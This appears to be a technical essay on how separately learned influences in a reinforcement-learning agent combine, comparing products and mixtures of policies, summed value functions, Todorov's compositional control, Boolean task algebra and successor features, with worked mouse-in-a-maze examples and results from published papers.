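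### What opinion pooling adds

Statisticians faced the same choice when they combined several experts' probability estimates. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) surveys this problem. Statisticians call the mixture the linear opinion pool. They call the product the logarithmic opinion pool when its exponents sum to 1, as in the geometric mean above. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues, 2022) reports that no pooling rule is universally accepted or best for every purpose. Researchers have instead worked out which properties each rule has.

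*Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) explains that if there are at least three possible outcomes, the linear pool is the only rule that keeps any opinion all members share and makes the group's probability for an event depend only on the members' probabilities for that event.

The logarithmic pool lacks the second property but has another, called external Bayesianity. If all members receive the same new evidence, updating each member's opinion before pooling gives the same result as updating the pooled opinion. Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986), in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, identified all the rules with this property, which include some besides the logarithmic pool.

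For the mouse, an extreme case of new evidence is a door that closes the path to the corner. Each influence then divides its probability between the remaining two paths in the old proportions:

| | To the cheese | Shared path | Odds, cheese to shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture, corner path open | 0.355 | 0.29 | 1.22 |
| Mixture, corner path closed | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Product, corner path open | 0.07 | 0.86 | 0.08 |
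| Product, corner path closed | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

When a door closes the corner influence's most likely path, that influence still controls the mouse half the time in the mixture, and it then nearly always sends the mouse down the shared path. In the product, the odds between the remaining paths don't change. Both influences and their product obey Luce's choice axiom, but the mixture violates it. Closing a path is therefore another way to tell the rules apart, as long as the door doesn't also change the influences.

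Dietrich and List argue that the right rule for combining opinions depends on where the opinions came from. If several experts studied the same evidence and all arrived at a probability of 0.9, the group should also say 0.9. If each had separate evidence that raised the probability to 0.9 from a much lower starting point, the group should go higher, because together its members know more than any one of them. For this case Dietrich and List recommend multiplying the probabilities, with a correction for any background information the experts share. If two such experts started from even odds, the group's probability would be 0.988.

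Learned influences are only loosely analogous to estimates of a fact, because a policy isn't an estimate, but the analogy raises a question about double counting. One influence might respond to the smell of cheese and another to the sight of it. If the two cues always occurred together in training, both influences may have learned the same thing, and with both gates at 1 their product would be more decisive than that training warrants. The verbal theory gives no rule for reducing the gates in such cases.

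The correction for shared background also matters when testing additivity. An experimenter who switches on only the cheese influence measures that influence together with everything else that affects the mouse, so multiplying two policies measured this way counts the background twice. In the earlier example, the baseline was 20% and each influence alone raised the figure to 50%. The plain product of the two measured policies would give 50% with both on, whereas dividing that product once by the baseline policy gives the additive model's correct prediction of 80%. The running example avoids the problem because the mouse is indifferent between the paths when neither influence is on.

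### A gated product and a routed mixture

*MCP* (Peng, Chang and colleagues, 2019), short for multiplicative compositional policies, uses a gated product of policies to control simulated animals and people. The system has eight basic policies, called primitives, and a gating network that gives each primitive a weight between 0 and 1. The weights need not sum to 1, so they match the independent gates that best fit the verbal theory. The primitives receive the state of the body, but only the gating network receives the goal, such as where the character should put a box.

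In training, the characters first learned to imitate recorded walking and turning movements. Peng and colleagues then fixed the primitives and trained a new gating network for each new task. This is close to the requirement that contributions stay stable while gates explain the differences in behaviour, but here the designers enforced it.

The actions are target angles for the joints, and each primitive gives a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) for each angle. For a single angle, if primitive $i$ has mean $\mu_i$, variance $\sigma_i^2$ and weight $w_i$, the product is another bell curve with mean

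$$\mu = \frac{\sum_i (w_i/\sigma_i^2)\,\mu_i}{\sum_i w_i/\sigma_i^2}$$

Suppose two primitives with weights of 1 have means of 0° and 30° for the same joint, with variances of 1 and 4. The combined mean is 6°, because the more precise primitive counts four times as much. A primitive can therefore control the legs and leave the arms to others by having low variances for the leg joints and high variances for the arm joints. The gate scales the primitive's influence on every joint by the same factor, so any difference between joints comes from the variances.

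The T-Rex in the comparison has 55 degrees of freedom (independent ways in which its body can move), against 23 for the two-legged robot. A score of 1 is the maximum possible return. The mixture activates one primitive at a time, and the last column is for a single network that receives a learned code in place of separate primitives:

| Character and task | Product | Mixture | Single network with code |
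|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged robot, walking in a given direction | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Two-legged robot, carrying a box | 0.58 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Two-legged robot, dribbling a ball | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.77 |
| Humanoid, dribbling a ball | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.75 |
| T-Rex, dribbling a ball | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.12 |

The mixture nearly matches the product at walking but fails at every task that requires several skills at once. Peng and colleagues attribute these failures to the mixture activating only one primitive per step. Dithering between primitives may also have contributed. Another of their systems also used one skill at a time but kept each for about 30 steps, or one second. It scored 0.55 at dribbling with the two-legged robot and 0.20 with the humanoid. It also differed from the mixture in other ways, including how it acquired its skills, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of keeping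 each skill longer.

These results are good evidence that a product combines movements better than a mixture. They are weaker evidence that behaviour needs separate influences, since the single network comes close to the product on three of the five tasks. In a further test, an ant-like robot learned to run in directions left out of its earlier training. The product scored 0.81, the single network 0.75, and a network trained from scratch 0.95. The product could learn new gates, but its fixed contributions limited how well it could do.

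Multiplying bell curves can also produce a bad compromise. Suppose one influence on a skier favours passing a tree on the left and another favours passing it on the right. Each is a bell curve centred one metre from the trunk, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. Their product is a bell curve centred on the trunk, with a standard deviation of 7 centimetres, because each influence gives hitting the tree a very low probability but gives the other's path a far lower one. A mixture keeps both peaks, so the skier passes the tree safely. The collision depends on the shape of the curves. If the skier could only go left, straight or right, and each influence gave a probability of 0.98 to its own side and 0.01 to each of the other options, the skier would go straight only 0.5% of the time under the product.

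*SMOSE* (2024) describes a mixture of experts for continuous control that is designed to be interpretable. Its gating network, called the router, scores the experts and selects which will act. The router and the experts are all linear functions, so their coefficients show how each variable affects the choice of expert and the action. The architecture allows several experts to act together, but *SMOSE* uses only one at each step to make the policy as sparse and readable as possible.

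A product and a mixture give the same policy when one gate is 1 and all the others are 0. A controller that works this way can show that hard switching between simple experts is enough for a task, but not how two active influences combine. A system called a "mixture of experts" may not be a mixture in the sense used here, which requires averaging the experts' probabilities. A network that averages its experts' logits before a softmax produces a product of policies. One that averages the steering angles its experts propose also compromises between them, and it too could send the skier into the tree.

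### Influences as agents that gain or lose

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, treat each influence as an agent, represented by a probability distribution over outcomes. An agent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives to that outcome. Lee and colleagues choose this utility because the usual training objective for language models rewards the log-probability of the training text. Applying a softmax to a weighted sum of the agents' utilities gives the logarithmic pool. The weights $\beta_i$ sum to 1, and the analysis concerns a single time step, so it does not include gates that vary with context.

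Both pools can also be derived from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_a P(a) \log [P(a)/Q(a)]$, which is large when $P$ gives substantial probability to an action that $Q$ nearly excludes. The logarithmic pool is the distribution $P$ that minimises $\sum_i \beta_i\, \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, P_i)$, so it avoids actions that any member nearly excludes, which produces the veto. The linear pool minimises $\sum_i \beta_i\, \mathrm{KL}(P_i \,\|\, P)$ instead, so it keeps actions that any member often takes, which produces the alternation.

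Lee and colleagues then ask when every member is better off in the group. Member $i$ gains if the group's behaviour scores higher by that member's utility than its own behaviour would:

$$\Delta_i = \sum_a P(a) \log P_i(a) - \sum_a P_i(a) \log P_i(a) > 0$$

At the original fork, both influences do worse combined than alone. Each scores −0.65 when it acts alone, −1.69 in the equally weighted logarithmic pool and −2.12 in the equal mixture. Lee and colleagues prove that all members can gain under the logarithmic pool if there are at least three outcomes. Their construction uses agents that favour the same outcome and differ only in their second choices. In a version for the mouse, each influence assigns probability 0.899 to the shared path, 0.10 to its own target and 0.001 to the other's target. The logarithmic pool takes the shared path 98% of the time and raises each influence's score from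 −0.33 to −0.20, whereas the equal mixture lowers it to −0.56.

"Gain" has an unusual meaning here, because an agent's expected score is highest when the group always chooses the agent's most probable outcome, even though the agent itself sometimes chooses others. In the second example, each influence gains largely because the group takes the shared path more reliably than the influence would alone.

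With only two outcomes, unanimous gain is impossible under the logarithmic pool. If agent $i$ gives the first outcome probability $x_i$ and the pool gives it $x$, then

$$\Delta_i = (x - x_i)\,\log\frac{x_i}{1 - x_i}$$

An agent gains only if the pooled probability of its favoured outcome is higher than the agent's own probability for it. The pooled probability always lies between those of the two agents. If they favour the same outcome, the more moderate agent therefore gains and the more extreme one loses, and if they favour opposite outcomes, both lose. This result requires the weights to sum to 1. If the gates are instead independent and each equals 1, two influences that assign the same outcome probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9 combine to give 0.97, and both gain.

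For the linear pool, unanimous gain is impossible with any number of outcomes. The proof takes the weighted average of the members' gains:

$$\sum_i \beta_i \Delta_i = \Big[\sum_i \beta_i H(P_i) - H(P)\Big] - \sum_i \beta_i\, \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, P_i)$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a distribution is. A mixture of different distributions is always less predictable than its members are on average, so the bracket is negative. The divergences are never negative, so subtracting them cannot raise the total. The average gain is therefore negative, so at least one member has a negative gain.

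The impossibility theorem for linear mixtures depends heavily on defining what an agent wants by what it tends to do. Suppose that one influence sends the mouse left 90% of the time but benefits only when it goes right, and that another sends it right 90% of the time but benefits only when it goes left. An equal mixture sends the mouse each way half the time, which raises each influence's chance of benefiting from 10% to 50%. Lee and colleagues use a similar example to show that everyone can gain under the logarithmic pool when welfare is separate from behaviour, and the equal mixture gives the same probabilities as that pool. The theorem therefore doesn't show in general that a network can't contain a mixture.

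It is also unclear why unanimous gain should matter for a trained network. Lee and colleagues treat it as a condition for a stable group, by analogy with economic agents, who can leave a coalition that makes them worse off. A contribution to a logit can't leave the sum, so the condition would matter only if training tended to weaken contributions that are worse off in the group. The framework does not model training that way.

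Other theorems in the paper confirm that a decomposition proves little by itself. Any distribution without zeros can be written as a logarithmic pool of distinct agents, for any number of agents above one and almost any choice of weights. Even if the experimenter fixes several of the agents in advance, adding two more is enough to reproduce the distribution. Splitting one agent into several leaves the group's behaviour unchanged if the parts pool to the original agent and their weights sum to its weight. However, an agent can benefit from the group while one of its parts loses, so whether every agent benefits can depend on how finely a theorist divides the same network.

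Lee and colleagues apply the framework to the Waluigi effect, in which training a language model to have a good trait makes it easier for users to draw out the opposite one. They consider a model whose personas have fixed distributions and adjustable weights. If the weight on one helpful persona rises, the weights on the other helpful personas don't fall, and the model's overall behaviour must stay nearly the same, then the weight on some opposed persona must also rise to offset the increase. Training that can change the model's behaviour more, or change the personas themselves, need not have this effect. Lee and colleagues add that the personas in their theorem are components of a probability model and need not correspond to identifiable circuits.

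## Adding up separately learned value functions

Products and mixtures combine what several influences would do. An agent can instead combine what they predict. Suppose that each influence has its own reward function, one that pays for cheese and another that pays for reaching the corner, and learns a Q-function for that reward. The agent then takes the action with the highest total:

$$Q_\Sigma(s,a) = \sum_i w_i\, Q_i(s,a)$$

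This resembles the additive model with Q-functions as contributions, except that the accuracy of each term now depends on what the agent will do later. An influence's Q-function may correctly predict what would happen if that influence alone controlled the agent, but be wrong when other influences also affect the agent's actions.

### Q-decomposition

In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars (2003) built agents of this kind from simpler subagents. Each subagent runs its own learning process on its own reward and passes its Q-values for every action to a central arbitrator, which picks the action with the highest sum. They preferred this to designs in which subagents only recommend actions. At the mouse's fork, for example, each influence would recommend its own target, and the arbitrator would receive no information that both rank the shared path second.

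Whether the sum is right depends on how the subagents learn. Suppose action $a$ takes the agent from state $s$ to state $s'$. Two standard learning rules move $Q_i(s,a)$ towards different targets:

$$\text{Sarsa: } r_i + \gamma\, Q_i(s', a') \qquad\qquad \text{Q-learning: } r_i + \gamma \max_{b} Q_i(s', b)$$

In Sarsa, $a'$ is the action the agent takes next. A Sarsa subagent therefore learns how much of its reward it will receive when the arbitrator chooses the actions, while a Q-learning subagent learns how much it would receive if it chose the actions itself from the next step onwards. Russell and Zimdars found that the whole agent reaches the best possible policy with Sarsa but not with Q-learning.

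The algebra behind the good case is short. As *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) proves, if the total reward is $\sum_i w_i R_i$ and every part is evaluated under the same policy $\pi$, then $Q^\pi = \sum_i w_i Q_i^\pi$ exactly, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. With Q-learning each part assumes a different policy, so the sum isn't the value of any policy at all. It also errs in a known direction. For positive weights,

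$$\sum_i w_i \max_{b} Q_i(s', b) \;\ge\; \max_{b} \sum_i w_i\, Q_i(s', b)$$

The left side uses the best next action for each influence separately, while the right side uses a single action for all of them. The two sides are equal only when one action is best for every influence. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) credits Russell and Zimdars with the term "illusion of control" for this mistake.

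### An agent that never moves

An agent stands where three corridors meet. Each corridor holds a reward of 1, one step away, and the discount factor is 0.9. The agent can enter a corridor or stay where it is. It has one influence per reward, each trained by Q-learning.

If the agent enters the first corridor, the first influence's reward arrives at once and scores 1. The other two influences are scored as if the agent will then walk back and enter their corridors, so their rewards arrive on the third step and each scores $0.9^2 = 0.81$. The total is 2.62. If the agent stays, all three influences are scored as if their rewards will arrive on the next step, so each scores 0.9. That total is 2.70, so the agent stays. The totals are the same on every later step, so the agent keeps staying and never collects a reward.

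One influence's value function rates entering a corridor 0.10 higher than staying, and each of the other two rates it 0.09 lower. Each value function is accurate if its own influence controls the agent from the next step on. But the three can't all be in control, and the summed value of staying counts three rewards as arriving on the same step.

The totals change if the influences assume something else about the agent's later actions:

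| Later actions that each influence assumes | Enter a corridor | Stay |
|---|---|---|
| The best ones for that influence | 2.62 | 2.70 |
| Random ones | 1.91 | 1.66 |
| Those of an agent that collects the rewards in turn | 2.47 | 2.22 |

In the second row, the agent is equally likely to take any of its four options at the centre, and equally likely to stay or return at the end of a corridor. Only the last row gives the rewards that an agent acting on the sum would collect. Sarsa can also reach those values from a bad starting policy. For example, if the agent always stays put, the true total is 0 for staying and 1 for entering a corridor, so the arbitrator would switch to entering a corridor.

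Learning correct values makes the influences depend on one another. If the agent visits the corridors in order, the third influence's value for entering the first corridor is 0.66, since the agent will visit the second corridor before the third. Without the second reward, it would be 0.81. An accurate Q-function for cheese therefore depends on everything else that influences the agent's actions. If an experimenter removed one influence, the remaining values would be for a policy the agent no longer follows, at least until further training corrected them.

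Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, call a state like the centre of the corridors an attractor. In their version, the agent has a fruit on three sides and a wall on the fourth, and pushes against the wall for ever. A state is an attractor if

$$\max_a \sum_i w_i\, Q_i(s,a) \;<\; \gamma \sum_i w_i \max_a Q_i(s,a)$$

In the example, this becomes 2.62 < 2.70. The agent's predicament resembles that of Buridan's ass, the donkey that dies between food and water because it can't choose between them, but the agent strictly prefers to stay, so a tie isn't the cause.

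With $n$ corridors, staying has the highest total value whenever the discount factor $\gamma$ is greater than $1/(n-1)$. Three corridors therefore trap the agent at any $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 1, and two never do. Laroche and colleagues prove a more general guarantee. If rewards are never negative and the agent can undo every move, there are no attractors when $\gamma$ is at most $1/(k-1)$, where $k$ is the number of actions. There are also no attractors if no influence assigns any action a lower value than losing a turn. That can hold in scheduling, where work on one job doesn't undo another, but not in a maze, where a step towards one reward is often a step away from another.

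A random push into any corridor would free this agent, because with two rewards left, moving scores 1.81 and staying scores 1.80. But an agent could also get stuck in a larger trap, wandering among similar states without ever pursuing any of its goals.

Laroche and colleagues saw the effect in a simplified Pac-Man game, with a maze of 76 positions, fruit on about half of them and two ghosts that moved at random. Each possible fruit position had its own value function. When each function was learned as if the agent would follow the best policy for that fruit alone, and the discount factor was 0.9, the player went straight to the middle of the maze and stood there until a ghost came close. Lowering the discount factor to 0.4 made the player nearly optimal, but a reward on the tenth step was then worth only 0.0003, so a little noise in the rewards hid distant fruit. When the values were instead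 based on the actions the whole agent would choose, a player with a discount factor of 0.9 did almost as well as the one with 0.4 and tolerated noise with a hundred times the variance.

In shard theory, influences that are sensible alone can be wrong in combination. The verbal theory does not rule this out, and the usual account of shard formation makes it quite likely, since each shard is reinforced in its own contexts. A network trained on situations with all three rewards in view would get no reward for standing still, so reinforcement would favour whatever got it moving. But a new situation might activate several influences together for the first time, and their scores would then rest on assumptions that held when each influence acted alone. The network would probably stall or dither on first encounters, and do so less with practice. There is no particular reason to expect this pattern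 if shards contribute to logits without predicting the future.

### Ms. Pac-Man

Summed value functions can also work very well. *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) applied them to the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, in which the player eats pellets in a maze while avoiding ghosts. For each place on the map, the system learned how useful each move would be for getting there if the player moved at random afterwards. For each pellet, fruit and ghost, it then multiplied the values for the object's current place by a number that reflected the object's worth, such as 10 for a pellet and −1,000 for a ghost. An object that wasn't on the screen added 0 to the value of every action.

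This is nearly the additive model with explicit gates. The values for a place are the contribution, and the multiplier is a gate that switches on when the object is present. All the value functions assume the same random policy, so their sum is exact, but only for a player who moves at random. Van Seijen and colleagues were surprised to find that taking the action with the highest sum still gave good routes in many navigation tasks.

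| Player | Fixed start | Random start |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid Reward Architecture | 25,304 | 23,770 |
| Human | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| Best earlier system | 6,673 | 2,251 |

A separate version scored 999,990, the highest score the game can display, but it did so by memorising move sequences that had completed a level and replaying them from the fixed start.

A standard learning method that received the positions of the objects as input scored only 2,423 and 589, so access to those positions does not explain the result. The designers had also split the reward by object, separated the map into places and added special components for exploration. The result is therefore good evidence that people can build a strong player by combining separate value functions, but not that ordinary training would produce one.

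In the first versions, scores rose to about 10,000 and then fell, because the values for avoiding ghosts overwhelmed those for the last few pellets and the player couldn't finish levels. The problem worsened as the player learned more about ghosts. Van Seijen and colleagues fixed it by rescaling the combined values of everything edible to lie between 0 and 1 and reducing the ghosts' multiplier to −10. This made each pellet's weight depend on how many others remained, so the gates were no longer independent. Laroche and colleagues' player had the same difficulty with the last fruit, even when its values accounted for the whole agent's choices. But each of their value functions received only part of the state, and the proof that such values lead to the best policy requires each to receive all of it.

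### Averaging soft Q-functions

The agents so far always take the action with the highest total. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning instead rewards unpredictability by adding $\alpha$ times the policy's entropy to the reward at each step. The best policy is then the softmax of $Q(s,a)/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the temperature and $Q$ is the soft Q-function, which counts future entropy bonuses along with future rewards. The logits are now Q-values divided by $\alpha$, so averaging two influences' soft Q-functions gives the product of their policies with both gates at 0.5.

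Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, asked how good that policy is for an agent whose reward is the average of the two rewards. The averaged function $Q_\Sigma$ can only be too high, and with a temperature of 1 the error has a limit:

$$Q_\Sigma(s,a) \;\ge\; Q^*(s,a) \;\ge\; Q_\Sigma(s,a) - C(s,a)$$

$$C(s,a) = \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\!\left[ D_{1/2}\big(\pi_1(\cdot \mid s') \,\|\, \pi_2(\cdot \mid s')\big) + \max_{a'} C(s',a') \right]$$

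$Q^*$ is the correct function for the average reward. $D_{1/2}$ is the Rényi divergence of order one half, which is 0 when the two policies are identical and infinite when they have no action in common. $C$ adds up the future disagreement between the policies along whichever path makes it largest. A second bound limits how much reward the combined policy loses. Haarnoja and colleagues expect the bounds to be loose, but the bounds imply that influences combine safely when they will agree later, or when each is indifferent to what the other cares about. If the two policies are deterministic and different, the divergence is infinite and the bound is uninformative.

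Their robot experiment was a favourable case. One policy had learned to stack Lego blocks with a robot arm, and another to steer around an obstacle towards the target block. With the obstacle in place, the stacking policy hit it every time and stacked the blocks in only 3 of 10 attempts, while the avoidance policy never stacked them. The combined policy avoided the obstacle and stacked the blocks in all 10 attempts. In a simulated task, one policy pushed a disc to a chosen horizontal position and another to a chosen vertical position. The combined policy pushed the disc close to the point that matched both positions, about as accurately as a policy trained directly on that target.

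Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, replaced the bound with an exact correction. For equal weights, the right function is the average minus

$$C(s,a) = -\alpha\gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\!\left[ \log \sum_{a'} \sqrt{\pi_1(a' \mid s')\, \pi_2(a' \mid s')}\; e^{-C(s',a')/\alpha} \right]$$

Suppose the mouse's choice at the fork is its last. The correction for each of the three paths is then 0, and the product correctly favours the shared path. The error arises one step earlier, in the value of walking to the fork. The sum inside the logarithm at that step is $2\sqrt{0.70 \times 0.01} + 0.29$, or about 0.46. With a temperature of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the average overstates the value by 0.70. If the two influences were identical, the sum would be 1 and the correction 0.

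An error of this kind can reverse a decision. Suppose the mouse is at a junction where the left turn leads to a room with cheese at one end and the corner at the other. Each is worth 1 to its own influence and 0 to the other, and the mouse has time to reach only one. The right turn leads to a spot worth 0.75 to both influences. Each influence alone favors left, and averaging their values gives 1 for left and 0.75 for right. But the mouse can satisfy only one influence by going left, so the left turn is really worth 0.5 on average, and the mouse should go right.

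Hunt and colleagues tested arrangements like this one, which they call "tricky", in a small grid and with a moving point, a jointed arm, a jumping ball and a four-legged robot. Plain averaging did badly on the tricky tasks. Generalized policy improvement, which picks the action with the highest value under any single known policy, also failed in the grid but did well with the ball and the four-legged robot. The corrected values led to good policies in all of these settings. However, the agent must learn a new correction function for each pair of influences, and learning the correction becomes much harder when more than two influences are active.

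The correction also matters for the test of additivity because it depends on both policies together, so separate contributions from cheese and the corner cannot supply it. At the same junction, with a temperature of 0.1, no discounting, and both rewards counted in full, an ideal agent's log-odds of going left rather than right are 2.5 with either reward alone. With neither reward they are 0.69, because the room on the left keeps two options open and the entropy bonus makes that slightly attractive. The additive model predicts log-odds of 4.31 with both rewards, a 99% chance of going left, but the ideal agent's log-odds are −4.31, so it goes right 99% of the time. A large interaction between two influences might therefore come from one circuit suppressing another, but it might equally come from an agent that looks ahead and adds up its rewards correctly. To separate these explanations, an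 experimenter should first test additivity where no later choice depends on the present one.

### Todorov's state-dependent mixture

In one class of problems, no correction is necessary. *Compositionality of optimal control laws* (Todorov, 2009) considers agents that minimize costs instead of maximizing rewards. Without control, the agent's state changes at random according to passive dynamics. The controller can choose any other probabilities for the next state, at a cost equal to their Kullback–Leibler divergence from the passive ones. The agent also incurs a running cost $q(x)$ in each state $x$ and a final cost where the episode ends.

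Let $v(x)$ be the lowest expected total cost from state $x$, and call $z(x) = e^{-v(x)}$ the desirability of the state. Todorov showed that desirability obeys a linear equation:

$$e^{q(x)}\, z(x) = \sum_{x'} p(x' \mid x)\, z(x')$$

where $p$ is the passive dynamics. Solutions of a linear equation can be added. If several tasks differ only in their final costs $f_k$, and a new task has the final cost $f = -\log \sum_k w_k e^{-f_k}$, then the desirability for the new task is $\sum_k w_k z_k(x)$ in every state. The best policy is a mixture of the separate best policies, with weights

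$$m_k(x) = \frac{w_k\, z_k(x)}{\sum_j w_j\, z_j(x)}$$

These weights are a context gate that follows from the costs alone. The fixed factor $w_k$ measures how well a component's aim fits the present task, and $z_k(x)$ grows as the agent gets closer to achieving that aim.

In the corridor with cheese five steps to the left and the corner five steps to the right, the gate makes the mouse reach one end sooner than fixed weights would. Suppose the mouse's passive behaviour is a random walk, every step has a cost of about 0.43, and each controller assigns an infinite cost to the other's end of the corridor. In the middle, each controller has a weight of 0.5. The cheese controller's weight rises to 0.88 one step towards the cheese and 0.98 after two. Although the mouse draws a controller afresh at every step, it reaches one end in 6.6 steps on average, compared with about 28 if both weights were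 fixed at 0.5. Todorov's simulated arm behaved similarly when it had two possible targets far apart. It went to one or the other depending on where it started, and could switch if knocked off course. With the targets closer together, it would instead interpolate between them.

The result covers only combinations in which the new final cost is low wherever any one component's final cost is low, so the agent pursues cheese or the corner, not both, as Haarnoja and colleagues point out. The influences must also have the same running cost. A cheese influence and a fear of open spaces could not be combined this way, because the fear would change that cost.

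Todorov's gate also differs from shard theory's. It depends on the agent's prospects, whereas a shard becomes active when the situation resembles those in which it was reinforced. In familiar mazes the two gates usually agree. They would disagree if a transparent barrier blocked the cheese, because the mouse would still see cheese, as it did in past successes, but the desirability of its position for getting cheese would fall sharply.

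### Logical combinations of goals

Averaging the rewards of two influences is a poor way to require that both be satisfied. Suppose a maze has three exits. Exits A and B satisfy the cheese influence, and exits B and C satisfy the corner influence, so only B satisfies both. A and C are two steps away, and B is fifteen. For each influence, the reward is 2 for an exit that satisfies it and 0 otherwise, and each step subtracts 0.1. The average reward is 1 for A and 2 for B, but after subtracting the steps, A is worth 0.8 and B is worth 0.5, so the mouse chooses A over B.

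Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020), in *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by giving the Q-function another input. $\bar Q(s,g,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ while heading for goal $g$, with a heavy penalty for ending up at any other goal. An ordinary Q-function wouldn't do, because the cheese influence's values near A describe only the trip to A and contain nothing about B. With the extra input, logic becomes arithmetic:

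$$\text{or: } \max(\bar Q_1, \bar Q_2) \qquad \text{and: } \min(\bar Q_1, \bar Q_2) \qquad \text{not: } \bar Q_{\text{all}} + \bar Q_{\text{none}} - \bar Q_1$$

$\bar Q_{\text{all}}$ belongs to the task that accepts every goal and $\bar Q_{\text{none}}$ to the task that accepts none. The agent then takes the action with the highest value for any goal. In the example, the minimum is 0.5 for B and −0.2 for both A and C, so the mouse starts the long walk to B. Nangue Tasse and colleagues proved that these rules give the best policy if actions have predictable results and the tasks differ only in the rewards for reaching their goals. *Compositional Instruction Following with Language Models and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on the method for agents that follow written instructions. Its 162 tasks include picking up a red key, which requires the "and" of the value functions for red objects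 and for keys.

Most of the separate value functions are redundant. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026), in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, prove that when each goal gives either a high or a low reward, the part of $\bar Q$ that concerns a given goal can take only two forms, one for each reward. Two learned functions are therefore enough for every task, whereas the original scheme would use eight for 40 goals. In their experiments, learning more than two brought no improvement.

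An agent of this kind has a single body of knowledge about how to get to each place and a list of the places it currently wants. Its cheese influence and its corner influence are just different lists. From the outside it would look like an agent with many context-dependent goals, but damage to the shared knowledge would impair all of them at once, unlike damage to one of Millidge's loosely coupled subnetworks. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes compositional methods, which rebuild a value function from an intermediate representation, from direct methods, which learn one value function that takes the reward as an input. A direct method can respond to a change of goals even though it has no separate parts to add up.

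Two functions may not be enough when actions have uncertain results. If the floor is icy and the quickest route to B passes the edge of A, the mouse might slip and leave by the wrong exit. Whether the shortcut is worth the risk depends on whether A is also acceptable, so the best route to B can change with the other goals. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof give a counterexample in which each set of wanted goals may need its own policy, so ten goals could require 1,024 policies in the worst case. But when Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested their rules on tasks with random transitions, the resulting policies were optimal or very close to it.

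## Successor features and choosing the best of several policies

Summed Q-functions go wrong because each one assumes a different policy for the rest of the episode. An agent can avoid this by evaluating one policy at a time for everything it cares about. For each policy, successor features forecast how much cheese it would bring and how often it would lead to the corner. When the agent's goals change, it can use these forecasts to re-evaluate the policy immediately.

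### From visits to features

In *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, Dayan (1993) argued that a learner should generalise between two states to the extent that similar states follow them. Dayan's successor representation describes a state by the expected discounted number of future visits to each state under a fixed policy. Multiplying each number by that state's reward and adding the results gives the value of the starting state.

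Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced visits with features, which can be any measurable aspects of a step, such as whether the mouse eats cheese on it. Suppose the reward at step $t$ is a weighted sum of features, $r_t = \sum_i w_i\, \phi_{i,t} = \phi_t \cdot w$. Then

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \phi_t \cdot w \,\Big|\, s, a, \pi\Big]$$

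$$= \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \phi_t \,\Big|\, s, a, \pi\Big] \cdot w = \psi^\pi(s,a) \cdot w$$

The vector $\psi^\pi(s,a)$ holds the successor features. We can move the weights outside the expectation because they stay the same throughout the episode. This puts everything that depends on the maze and the policy in $\psi$ and everything that depends on the agent's goals in $w$. Each component of $\psi$ is a Q-function for an agent whose only reward is that feature, so any method that learns Q-functions can learn it.

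For example, a mouse stands in a corridor with the cheese three steps to its left and the corner two steps to its right. One feature is 1 on the step that reaches the cheese, the other is 1 on the step that reaches the corner, and either event ends the episode. The mouse has learned one policy that always heads for the cheese and another that always heads for the corner. With a discount factor of 0.9, the successor features, cheese first, are:

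| | Step left | Step right |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese policy | (0.81, 0) | (0.66, 0) |
| Corner policy | (0, 0.73) | (0, 0.90) |

The value of 0.66 is for a mouse that steps right and then follows the cheese policy back, reaching the cheese on its fifth step. With weights of 1 for cheese and 0.5 for the corner, the best value is 0.81, for stepping left and then following the cheese policy. The highest value under the corner policy is 0.45. If the weights are swapped, the highest value is 0.41 under the cheese policy and 0.90 under the corner policy, so the mouse steps right without having learned anything new.

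A change in the maze is harder to handle. If someone blocked the way to the cheese, the table would still contain 0.81 until the mouse had relearned its successor features. An experimenter could recognise such an agent because it adapts quickly to new goals but slowly to new walls. In *Fast reinforcement learning through the composition of behaviours*, Barreto, Hou and colleagues (2020) describe successor features as a compromise between a full model of the world and a single stored number for each choice. They also cite research suggesting that people and animals sometimes decide this way.

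### Generalized policy improvement

In the corridor, the mouse looked for the largest value in the whole table. Generalized policy improvement turns this into a rule for every state:

$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a)$$

For each action, the agent works out how well it would do by taking that action and then following one stored policy for good. It takes the best action, then repeats the comparison in the next state, where a different policy may come out on top. The theorem of Barreto and colleagues guarantees that the resulting policy is at least as good as every stored one, from every state and after every first action:

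$$Q^\pi(s,a) \ge \max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a)$$

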